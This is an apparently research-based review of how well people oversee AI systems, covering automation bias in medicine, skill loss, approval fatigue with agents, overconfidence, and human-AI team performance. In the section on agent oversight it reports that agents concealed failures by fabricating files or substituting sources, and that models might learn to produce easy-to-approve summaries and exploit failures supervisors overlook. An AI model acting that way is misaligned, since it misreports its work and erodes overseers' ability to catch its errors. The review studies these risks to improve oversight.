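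Part of the argument needs changing before it applies to AI. A power-plant operator has seconds or minutes to take over, but a claims handler can leave a doubtful draft until the next day. Checking work can also be easier than doing it. For example, a developer can run a test on code she could not have written quickly herself. Without such a test, the claims handler needs much the same knowledge to recognise a wrong refusal as to decide the claim.

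### What doctors catch with current AI

Medicine provides most of the recent measurements, because researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis. Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran one of the more direct tests in 2025. They asked 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy to diagnose six written cases with the help of ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That half scored about 73% on average, compared with about 85% for the other half.

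The average loss covers all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors lowered scores only in those three, the loss there was about 23 percentage points. The course had taught the physicians to evaluate AI output critically, so this kind of training evidently left much of the problem unsolved. The experiment had no untrained group, though, and untrained physicians might have done worse.

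*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a milder effect among pathologists and other medical experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to the AI's side. They corrected an error in 29 of these cases and gave up a correct judgement in 38, or 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not change how often they gave up a correct judgement, but their estimates were less accurate when they were in a hurry.

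*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports an even lower figure. The team presenting the AI system ran a randomised trial in which each pathologist worked both with and without it. Accuracy was lower with the AI in 32 observations (0.6% of the total), and 12 of those met the team's strict definition of harm from adopting wrong output. Accuracy improved with the AI more often than it fell.

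These percentages are less reassuring than they look because they are shares of all cases, including the many in which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. The hit rate counts only the cases in which the AI was wrong. The lung trial had roughly 5,300 observations. If the AI was wrong in 5% of them, the 12 harmful cases are under 5% of its errors, but if it was wrong in 1%, they are more than a fifth. The trial supports the claim that the AI did little net damage in that setting, which is what a hospital buying it most wants to know, but it is weaker evidence that pathologists are good at spotting the AI's mistakes.

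Experiments with planted errors may not show how often doctors catch an AI system's mistakes at work. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong, and Qazi and colleagues made half of the recommendations wrong for one group. Few hospitals would use a tool with so many errors. Doctors who see that many may become suspicious and catch a larger share of them than they would at work. But planted errors may also be more plausible than the ones an AI system makes naturally, which would lead doctors to catch a smaller share in the experiment.

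An AI system can make people more accurate and still lead them to rely on it when they shouldn't. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both effects from an online study in which physicians read cases with a language model's help. Explanations have not solved the problem so far. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found in a randomised study that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and that visual explanations did not remove the effect. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained errors.

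Comparable figures for code review are harder to get from company records. At the software firm that He and colleagues studied, nobody knows how many faults the code contained, so nobody can calculate what share reviewers found.

### Loss of skill

The studies above measure what people miss while the AI is running. Bainbridge also worried that people would get worse at the task itself. The best-known test of this with modern AI comes from four Polish colonoscopy centres, where Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors who had begun to use software that marks suspected growths on the video. They compared examinations the doctors performed without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

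Venet Osmani, who works on clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the software arrived, so tired or hurried doctors could explain the decline. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to use the software, and patients examined without it after it arrived may have differed from those examined before. Three months is also a short time for very experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have changed how they look at the screen, expecting the software to draw their attention to growths. That would be easier to reverse, but until then patients examined without the software would fare no better than if their doctors had lost the skill.

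The result gives reason to worry that doctors lose skill, but it is not a good measure of how fast. To measure that, a hospital would have to randomly choose which doctors use the software, then test all of them without it.

### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because using agents erodes the attention, judgement and knowledge that a supervisor needs. They think the way companies currently design and deploy agents makes this worse.

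The argument starts with the supervisor, who uses the agent for her own purposes but is also supposed to guard against its errors. Because the agent repeatedly asks for permission, she stops paying close attention to what she approves, which is known as approval fatigue. To judge a request properly, she would have to track the agent's plan, earlier actions, tools and current state, and most of this goes by too fast to read.

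Over months, she hands over the work that would have kept her in practice. She may then approve plans because they read smoothly. If the developer treats her approvals as evidence of success and trains the next model on them, that model may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve, and she will scrutinise its work even less. Mitchell and colleagues add that a model could learn which failures supervisors tend not to look for.

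The evidence behind these steps varies widely. For approval fatigue, Mitchell and colleagues cite a post by Anthropic about its coding agent, an unsigned online encyclopedia entry, a working paper on ways to trap agents, and a 2013 study of boredom among people supervising several unmanned vehicles. The rise of auto-approval in Anthropic's usage records is consistent with approval fatigue, but also with growing and justified trust.

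The best direct evidence on how people supervise agents comes from Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu's study of experienced developers at work. The developers took an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, and felt distant from code they had to review. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that supervising agents made anyone worse at supervising them.

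The sources on loss of skill cover automation other than AI agents. They include the colonoscopy study, research on people who wrote essays with a chatbot, and experiments from the 1990s on operators who had to take over from automated systems. In the essay study, recordings of brain activity showed weaker connectivity among chatbot users, but this doesn't show that people would miss an agent's mistakes. Other experiments have tested how agents themselves behave. Guo and colleagues, for example, showed that agents conceal failures by fabricating files or substituting sources. Those experiments support the claim that agents' failures are difficult for supervisors to detect, but they don't show how often supervisors detect them.

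Mitchell and colleagues call the training loop "potential". Its parts are plausible, since other researchers have found that people prefer chatbots that flatter them and give good ratings to conversations that leave them with a less accurate view of reality. Nobody has yet shown the whole loop in an agent, from tired supervisors to a measurable change in the trained model.

The slogan also combines two processes with different timescales. Fatigue sets in within minutes or hours and lifts after a rest. Skill loss, if the colonoscopy result holds up, takes months to appear and may take practice to reverse. A supervisor could have one without the other. For example, a developer who spends half her week writing code by hand may still be tired enough late on a Friday to approve requests without reading them.

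Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to learn how they behave. The first argument is sound, but the second also weakens their own case, because findings about older automation are a less certain guide to systems that differ so much from it. They also argue that better explanations and logs will not suffice, because people rarely study them in detail and may trust a system more because of them. The medical findings on explanations support this argument. Finally, they reject the idea that better-aligned models will make supervision unnecessary, because it relies on advances nobody has demonstrated.

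### Remedies and how well they work

Mitchell and colleagues propose about two dozen remedies. Several make the supervisor think before she sees or approves the agent's answer. She might record her own view first, choose whether to look at the AI's advice, or answer a question such as what evidence would change her mind. Buçinca and colleagues tested such measures in 2021 and found that they reduced overreliance on AI. Users tended to dislike them, so a company that judges its product by user satisfaction has a reason to leave them out.

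Recording one's own view first may not be enough. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave up 38 correct judgements even though they had already made an initial estimate. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors received AI advice as either a first or a second opinion. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, which suggests the order may matter less than one would hope.

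Other proposals save people's attention for decisions that need it. An organisation can define what the agent may do without asking, let software check whatever requires no judgement, and have the agent present related changes in one finished batch instead of making many separate requests. This should help if repetition is the problem, but a supervisor who gets one large request an hour might skim that too. Mitchell and colleagues don't measure which effect is stronger.

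The evidence for breaks is older and better. It includes Mackworth's results and an experiment, described by Klein and Feltmate, in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in detection. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest moving people between tasks and sharing long watches among several people. Breaks don't help with lost skill, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly work without AI. The World Economic Forum article makes the same recommendation and compares it to the requirement that pilots regularly fly without the autopilot. Both proposals follow from Bainbridge's argument, but neither source reports a trial showing how much practice an AI supervisor needs to stay competent.

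Evidence is mixed on whether training reduces automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent it, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. In other experiments, training reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, although training aimed at automation bias helped student pilots make fewer errors of omission. The content of the training may explain some of the difference. Several studies described in the National Academies chapter found that people who first practised with frequent signals later detected more of them than people who had practised with rare ones, even when signals in the later test were rare for both groups. Practice on cases full of errors may therefore help more than a lecture about bias. Planted errors can also be used to check supervisors routinely, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend as well.

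People also do better when they have to answer for the result. Skitka and colleagues found that participants made fewer automation bias errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Mitchell and colleagues propose rewarding careful oversight, assigning it to people who don't benefit when the agent's output is approved, and dropping targets based purely on volume. The firm that He and colleagues studied had set its engineers such a target.

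## Can people judge how well they are doing with AI?

A claims handler who knew which of her approvals were doubtful could recheck those and catch more errors without reading more drafts. To do this, she has to monitor her own judgement, including her judgement of work that an AI system partly did for her. In experiments, people are only slightly more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, and on average they overestimate how well they are doing. Some remedies seem to help, but they usually take extra time, and people tend to dislike them.

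### What a user has to judge

*The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kewenig and colleagues, 2023) compares the user of a generative AI system to a manager who delegates to a team. The manager has to know what she wants, break it into tasks she can explain, judge the results with the right amount of confidence, and change her plans if necessary. People who use AI to produce text or code need the same abilities, even if they have never managed anyone.

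The user first has to ask whether she knows what she wants. A claims handler might ask for a letter refusing a claim without having decided whether the customer should just understand the reason or send in a missing receipt. She would probably notice that she hadn't decided if she wrote the letter herself, but an AI system will produce a complete letter anyway.

Once she has the letter, she has to ask whether she can assess it. Her confidence should depend on her competence as well as on how good the letter looks. She may be an excellent judge of its tone but a poor judge of whether its paragraph on flood damage is legally sound.

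To decide whether to delegate the task at all, she also has to compare how well she would do it with and without AI. In *SCAN*, Tsim and Gutoreva (2026) propose that people start by asking what they know about the task. Someone who could do it alone can delegate it and verify the result. Someone who knows part of it can use AI to fill the gap, while someone who knows nothing can get an answer but can't check it. Tasks that need a mentor's judgement or an accountable person stay with people.

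Tsim and Gutoreva offer no data on whether this procedure works. It relies on people knowing what they know, and beginners often don't. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Cleary and colleagues in which 157 first-year medical students examined virtual patients. Between 95% and 98% of them overestimated their performance.

### Bias and sensitivity

To measure this kind of judgement, researchers ask people how confident they are in each answer and compare their confidence with the results. A person's bias is their mean confidence minus their accuracy, so someone who is 80% confident on average and right 70% of the time has a bias of +10 percentage points. Bias is the simplest measure of calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, but it is crude because overconfidence in some answers can cancel out underconfidence in others.

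Sensitivity is the extent to which a person is more confident when she is right than when she is wrong. Researchers often measure it by the area under a curve (AUC), which is the probability that she was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means her confidence contains no information about which answers are right, and an AUC of 1 means it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

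Suppose Maya and Paul each answer ten questions with the help of AI. Both get seven right, and both are 80% confident on average, so they have the same bias. But Paul reports 80% every time, while Maya reports 92% for each right answer and 52% for each wrong one. His AUC is 0.5 and hers is 1. If each has time to recheck three answers, Maya picks the three she is least sure of and finds all her errors. Paul has to pick at random and finds 0.9 of his errors on average.

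Paul could remove his bias by reporting 70% every time. He would then be perfectly calibrated on these ten questions but no better at finding his mistakes. But bias still matters if, for example, Maya's office required her to recheck any answer she rated below 80%. If she had reported 99% for her right answers and 90% for her wrong ones, her AUC would still be 1, but she would recheck nothing.

### Better scores and inflated estimates

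*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people did with ChatGPT and how well they thought they had done. In the first study, 246 people in the United States solved 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), with a ChatGPT window beside each problem. They had to send at least one prompt per problem. After each answer they rated their confidence on a slider, and at the end they estimated how many problems they had solved.

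Participants using ChatGPT solved an average of 12.98 problems (65%). In an earlier study by Jansen and colleagues, 3,543 people solved an average of 9.45 of the same problems without AI, so ChatGPT probably raised scores by about three and a half points. But the participants using ChatGPT thought they had solved 16.50 (82%), about three and a half too many.

Participants also overestimated ChatGPT, expecting it to solve 17.74 of the 20 problems by itself when it averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. This may explain much of their error about their own scores, since anyone who thinks the AI gets about 18 right and mostly follows it will expect a high score. Working through the problems didn't correct that error. On average, they estimated their own score at 15.96 before they started and slightly higher afterwards.

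Their sensitivity was also low. Average confidence was 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones, and the mean AUC was 0.62. For 36 of the 246 participants, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. A typical participant who rechecked the answers she was least sure of would have found only a few more errors than if she had picked answers at random.

Fernandes and colleagues also looked for the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate themselves most. The lowest-scoring group overestimated their scores by about 4.5 points, and the highest-scoring group by about 1.7. That difference doesn't prove the effect, because if everyone guesses 16 or 17, the lowest scorers will automatically overestimate the most. They used a statistical model to separate this pattern from real differences in self-knowledge, and found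 the effect in Jansen's participants, who had no AI, but not in their own.

Participants who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated themselves slightly more. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, calls this "a very striking effect" in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. However, the correlation was only 0.21, so technical knowledge accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. This is weak evidence that learning about AI makes people worse at judging themselves, but it doesn't support the hope that technical training will make them better at it. The university also states that all participants overestimated their performance, whereas the paper describes some as very accurate.

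People tend to overrate themselves without AI as well, and Jansen's participants were a different group, so the first study can't show how much of the overestimation came from using ChatGPT. The second study, with 452 people, included its own group without AI. It found the same pattern even though it paid participants for judging themselves accurately, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

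The first study used a version of ChatGPT from May 2024. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports that a language model has since answered every question on an official LSAT correctly. Someone who copied that model's answers to the study's 20 problems would probably score close to 20, so an estimate of 16.50 would be too low. Overestimation can therefore disappear on a task because the AI has improved, even if people are no better at judging their own performance. On tasks where current models make mistakes, users still have to work out which answers are wrong.

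### Misleading cues

People who work without AI can learn something about their ability from the work they produce. As *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) points out, a novice's essay usually reads as though a novice wrote it. With AI, a novice can produce an essay that looks like an expert's, so she can no longer judge from its quality how well she understands the subject.

The length of an explanation can also mislead people. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025), people judged how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. They trusted answers with longer explanations more, even though these answers were no more accurate. The participants were judging the model, not themselves, but a user who adopts an answer because its explanation is long will also be too confident in her own work.

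A wrong explanation can do more damage. Tsim and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which medical students saw misleading explanations written by AI. Their diagnoses were less accurate than without any explanation. They also lost sensitivity, meaning that their confidence no longer tracked whether they were right, so they could not have used their doubts to find their mistakes.

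### Developers who thought they were faster

Users also have to judge whether AI saves them time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomised trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each of the 246 tasks.

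Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%. After the trial, they believed it had cut the time by 20%, but tasks had actually taken 19% longer with AI. Outside experts were no more accurate, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%.

The 19% figure comes from working times that the developers recorded themselves, so they may have known quite well how long each task took and still misjudged the difference AI made. A developer does each task only once, either with or without AI, so to judge the difference she has to guess how long the task would have taken the other way. The trial avoided that guess by comparing many randomly assigned tasks.

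The estimate of the slowdown was imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Only 44% of the developers had previously used Cursor, the main AI tool in the trial, and the results may not apply to people working on smaller or less familiar projects. The choice of tasks may also have affected the result. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. He thought it would be a mistake to still be citing the result three months later.

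METR began a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so for both groups AI could have made no difference.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, had trouble reporting how long a task took.

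The missing tasks and people are mostly those that developers expected AI to help a lot, so the true time saving is probably larger than the estimates. METR now thinks it likely that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it can't say how much more. The 19% slowdown is best read as a finding about particular developers using early-2025 tools.

In the first trial, developers misjudged AI's effect on their working time by about 40 percentage points. Better tools may since have brought the actual effect closer to what they believed. If AI now saves 20% of their time and they still believe it saves 20%, they are right, but they haven't necessarily learned to judge it. When METR (2026) published a survey on AI use in May, it knew of no other study that had compared people's own estimates with an experiment on the same people and the same measure. The size of the gap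 today is therefore unknown.

In that survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent thought AI had made their work three times as fast. Asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because AI makes people more willing to do minor tasks. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time, even though the project hardly needs one.

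Seven respondents gave answers of ten times or more on at least two of the questions about value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have led them to correct their estimates, or to overcorrect. The survey is also a weak guide to technical workers in general, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

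Records of output don't rely on people's opinions, but they require other assumptions. Kwa (2026), at METR, used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He calculates that coding agents have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher achieves, if a line of code is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree with him, and lines of code may well be worth less now that they take so much less effort to write.

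### Remedies and their costs

A common proposal is for AI systems to explain their answers so that users can check the reasoning. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested this on tasks that included LSAT questions, using an AI system about as accurate as the participants. The AI's advice improved participants' results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

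A useful explanation would lead people to accept more of the AI's correct answers and fewer of its incorrect ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compares how often people agree with correct predictions and how often they recover from incorrect ones. One of its experiments tests the expert-written explanations from Bansal and colleagues, as well as displaying the AI's probability for each answer. With 20 people in each condition, the experiment could detect only large differences.

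A displayed probability is quick to read and gives people something besides length or polish to judge an answer by. Steyvers and colleagues found that when explanations reflected the model's own confidence, people judged its accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This works only if the model's confidence is informative. A system that shows 80% beside every answer doesn't help its user tell which answers are right.

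Users can also commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. This only partly protects them from bad advice, as the experts who gave up correct estimates of tumour cells showed. But it leaves a record of what they would have decided alone. A handler could do this for one claim in ten and later compare her first answers, her final answers and the outcomes. She would then know whether AI improves her decisions, which METR's developers could only guess. She would have to work through those claims herself before getting any help.

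In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy for the user's first problem, not knowing exactly what she wants. They asked 297 people to write two professional briefs with AI, one about a four-day week for city employees and one about hybrid work. For the first brief, about half of them had to go through two extra panels before the AI wrote a draft. In one, they specified the message, the reader and the result they wanted. In the other, they chose how to analyse the problem, how to structure the brief and what to consider. The options adapted to each person's request.

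The panels improved the briefs a little. A language model that graded the briefs scored those written with the panels 0.09 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4. Human raters read 117 of the 594 briefs, and their scores showed a larger advantage for the panels in the 107 that the researchers used to check the model's grades. The work also took much longer with the panels, averaging 27.8 minutes compared with 16.4 without them. People who used the panels reported a higher mental load (4.7 compared with 4.0 on a ten-point scale), felt less in control and rated the AI as less helpful.

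Nobody had the panels for the second brief. People who had used them before still wrote slightly better briefs and clearer prompts, and they took no longer than the others. The eleven extra minutes therefore helped with both briefs, but we don't know whether they would help with a later one, because both briefs were written in the same session. Three days later, people who had used the panels were also more likely to remember what they had written about, but only about half of the participants answered that survey.

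Kewenig and colleagues conclude that people's sense of ease can understate the value of such support. They may be right, but someone who spends 70% longer on a brief for a small improvement can reasonably call the AI less helpful. The study's clearer evidence of poor self-knowledge is that participants who had used the panels did not report setting clearer goals, although their later prompts showed that they did. The experiment did not test whether the panels made anyone better at judging a finished brief, so it provides little evidence about bias or sensitivity.

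Other studies suggest that the most effective help is not always the most popular, and that its benefits can come late. Ghosh and colleagues compared several ways of making people think before accepting a plan written by AI, and the one that reduced overreliance most was not the one people found most helpful. In another experiment, students who had to produce ideas before consulting a language model did no better at first but gained the most on a later task without AI.

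People may therefore skip such measures when they can. In the second writing task, 40% of participants copied much of the task description into their prompts, even though the writers of the best briefs could earn a £20 bonus. More than a third of those who had just used the panels did so.

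## How can anyone tell whether people and AI work well together?

People can badly misjudge how much AI helps them, so a team that wants to know has to measure its results and compare them with a baseline. On average in experiments, people do better with AI than without it, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. Message counts, trust ratings and lines of code are easier to measure than results, but they can rise while results stay the same.

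### Two baselines

Suppose a claims handler decides 80% of claims correctly alone, the agent decides 88% correctly alone, and together they decide 85% correctly. Augmentation is the team's result minus the person's, which is 5 percentage points here. Complementarity requires the team to beat both the person and the agent working alone, and this team falls 3 points short of the agent. Over 1,000 claims, the handler makes 50 fewer errors with the agent's help, but the insurer would avoid another 30 by sending out the agent's drafts unchanged.

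The first figure is easy to mistake for the second. If the law or the insurer's own rules require a person to decide, the insurer needs only augmentation, which shows how much the agent helps. If the insurer could automate the decision, it also needs to know whether the handler makes the agent's decisions better or worse.

A team can do worse than its better member because someone has to settle the cases on which the two disagree. Suppose 100 claims divide like this when the handler and the agent decide separately:

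| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Handler right | 71 | 9 |
| Handler wrong | 17 | 3 |

Combining the two decisions changes little on the 74 claims where both are right or both are wrong, so the result depends on the 26 where only one of them is right. The handler gets 17 of these right if she always sides with the agent, for a team score of 88, and 9 right if she always trusts herself, for a team score of 80. A team that scores 85 got 14 of them right, and it would need at least 18 to beat the agent alone.

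Knowing that the agent is better on average doesn't get the handler to 18, because the best she can do with that knowledge is follow the agent every time. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) cites a proof that complementarity is generally impossible if the rule for combining two decisions uses only each side's overall accuracy. For each claim, the handler needs some sign of which of them is right. If she always had one, the team would score 97. But people's confidence is often a weak sign, as it was for the participants who solved LSAT problems with ChatGPT.

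### What the experiments found

The best-known evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the AI in these experiments was of older kinds that classify or predict. Because the experiments measured performance in different ways, the researchers converted each difference in performance to standard deviations, using a measure called Hedges' g. By convention, a g of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

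Teams did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. This second comparison varied by task: teams did worse by 0.27 when people chose among fixed options, but better by 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. Only 34 results concerned creative tasks, too few to rule out a true gain of zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

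Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally than decision-making, with a person supplying the idea and AI filling in routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three experiments gave them separate parts of the task in advance.

Whether people or the AI did better alone made an even larger difference. The team beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One group of researchers showed both patterns with the same interface, the same participant pool and an equally accurate AI system. People scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People scored 81% at identifying birds, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

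Vaccaro and colleagues' proposed explanation is that people who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to trust the AI's advice on it. The design of the experiments also matters, because in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision, even when the AI was better at the task.

Generative AI has not changed the overall pattern so far. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the 2024 analysis. Human-AI teams did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. This shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, and the shortfall shrinks to 0.20 when the most unusual experiments are excluded.

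Only 54 of the 451 experiments allowed the second comparison, which requires measuring the AI alone. Most of this research therefore can't show whether adding a person improved on the AI alone. The estimated gain over people alone may also be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished.

AI agents did nearly all the work of the new analysis, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and had a model from another company check further samples. That model found no wrong figures in the 30 papers whose numbers it reviewed, but different models can make similar mistakes, and the researchers call for larger independent audits. The new analysis agrees with the 2024 one, which people compiled by hand, and this is a reason to take its main results seriously.

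Teams in which the person and the AI handled different parts of the task did better on both comparisons. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people alone, although in 2024 they had made no significant difference. These patterns are only suggestive, because the experiments differed in many other ways and the researchers tested many possible influences.

### Does a person still add anything to a stronger AI?

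In the 2024 analysis, when an AI was better than people at decisions scored only on accuracy, adding a person made the results worse on average. This situation is probably more common with current models, because models overtake people on more tasks as they improve. The 2026 analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, many of which probably used models weaker than today's.

However, an accuracy score counts every error equally, even though some errors cost an insurer far more than others. Suppose five of the agent's 120 errors in 1,000 claims cost 10,000 dollars each and the others cost 100 dollars each, for a total of 61,500 dollars. If the handler catches four of the five expensive errors but adds small ones, the team might make 150 errors that cost only 24,900 dollars. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about radiology and bail decisions, where a person may be worth including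 if she prevents rare but very harmful errors. An insurer would have to check that the handler does prevent such errors, since people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare.

Both meta-analyses also leave out tasks that neither partner could do alone. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that comparing people with and without AI doesn't show how a gain came about. They propose examining what information each partner has about the right answer. This information can be redundant (both have it), unique (only one has it) or synergistic (it appears only when they combine what they have). For example, the agent may have read the date on a receipt, while the handler has learned the date of the power cut from a phone call. Only the two dates together show whether the claim is valid.

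This helps an insurer decide what to do about a gain. If the handler does better only because she copies what the agent already knows, the agent could do the work without her. If the gain comes from matching the two dates, the insurer needs both the handler and the agent, or has to give the agent access to the phone call. The method is less practical as a routine measure. Researchers calculate these quantities in several ways, some of which rest on incompatible assumptions, and the full calculation becomes unmanageable with six or more sources of information.

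### Ability alone and ability with AI

Averages hide differences between people. A handler who is excellent alone may be mediocre at working with an AI agent, and a manager who assigns people to AI-assisted work would want to know that. Subtracting each person's score without AI from their score with AI is a crude measure, because the questions may have been harder in one condition, and someone who gets 90% right alone can't gain more than 10 percentage points.

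Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, address this with item response theory, a method that test designers use to compare people who answered different questions. It places people's ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. In the simplest version, the probability of a right answer is

1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Riedl and Weidmann estimate separate abilities for working alone and for working with AI. A person whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Her chance is 73% if her ability is one unit above the difficulty, and 88% if it is two units above. Suppose two handlers are each one unit above a typical claim when they work alone. If working with the agent raises one of them to two units above and the other to three, their chances of getting the claim right become 88% and 95%. The second handler is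 better at working with the agent.

Riedl and Weidmann applied the method to 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, raised people's performance by 29 percentage points, and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. They call this gain "synergy", but they measured it against people working alone, so it is augmentation and doesn't show that the teams did better than the AI alone.

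The two abilities were distinct. People who were good at working out what others know and adapting to it did better with AI, but no better alone. Among people using AI, the most able still performed best, but the less able gained most, perhaps partly because they had more room to improve. The study doesn't show that training people to take another's perspective would make them better at using AI. The ability it measured may also depend on the model, since users of a model that asks good questions may need less of that ability.

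Testing the AI alone can't replace testing the team either. In *ChatBench* (2025), Chang and colleagues collected answers to the same 396 questions from AI alone, users alone and users working with AI, using GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. They found that a model's accuracy alone did not predict how accurate users were with its help. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that the AI field should switch to evaluating human-AI teams, because tests of what AI can do alone steer developers towards replacing people.

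### Measures of how a team works

Researchers can't tell from a team's scores why it got poor results, so they examine the team's processes, mostly with measures designed for teams of people. Communication measures record who contacts whom, how often, and whether people offer information before anyone asks. Coordination measures track whether team members share information and act when others need them to. For example, an agent that notices a missing weather record coordinates well if it alerts the handler before she phones the customer.

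Shared understanding is harder to measure. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a model by the engineer Mica Endsley that divides awareness of a situation into perception, comprehension and projection. For example, a handler notices that the weather record is missing (perception), understands that the power cut is therefore unproven (comprehension), and expects the agent to recommend a refusal (projection). Team members share awareness to the extent that they have the same understanding of the things they all need to know. Researchers can test part of this by asking people to predict what an AI system will do in various situations.

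In 2022, the National Academies committee described how researchers adapt such measures to human-AI teams. Researchers can give team members questionnaires or have observers rate the team, but they increasingly use records that the team produces anyway, mostly of its communication. They analyse the pattern of messages more often than the content. Software can now score some of this automatically. Some methods don't carry over easily. For example, researchers sometimes measure how closely teammates' brain activity matches, but an AI system has no obvious counterpart to that signal.

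The committee thought that collecting something like sensor data from an AI system was more promising than giving it a survey. It also found that researchers had produced many competing measures of trust, people's understanding of AI systems and the quality of explanations, without establishing which are reliable and valid. A good score on one of these measures is therefore weak evidence that a team performs well.

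Process measures are more useful than scores for results when finding out what went wrong. The committee cites a 2018 study by McNeese and colleagues in which an AI teammate volunteered less information than people did. Over time, the people also volunteered less, and the team's coordination suffered. A score for results would have shown that the team was struggling, but not why.

*Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025) shows how hard it can be to infer a cause from process measures. Teams of three steered a spacecraft through a series of rings in virtual reality. One member controlled left and right, one up and down, and one the speed. Ten teams consisted of three participants. In twelve others, two participants flew with an expert experimenter with a disguised voice, whom the researchers introduced as "Alice", an advanced AI agent.

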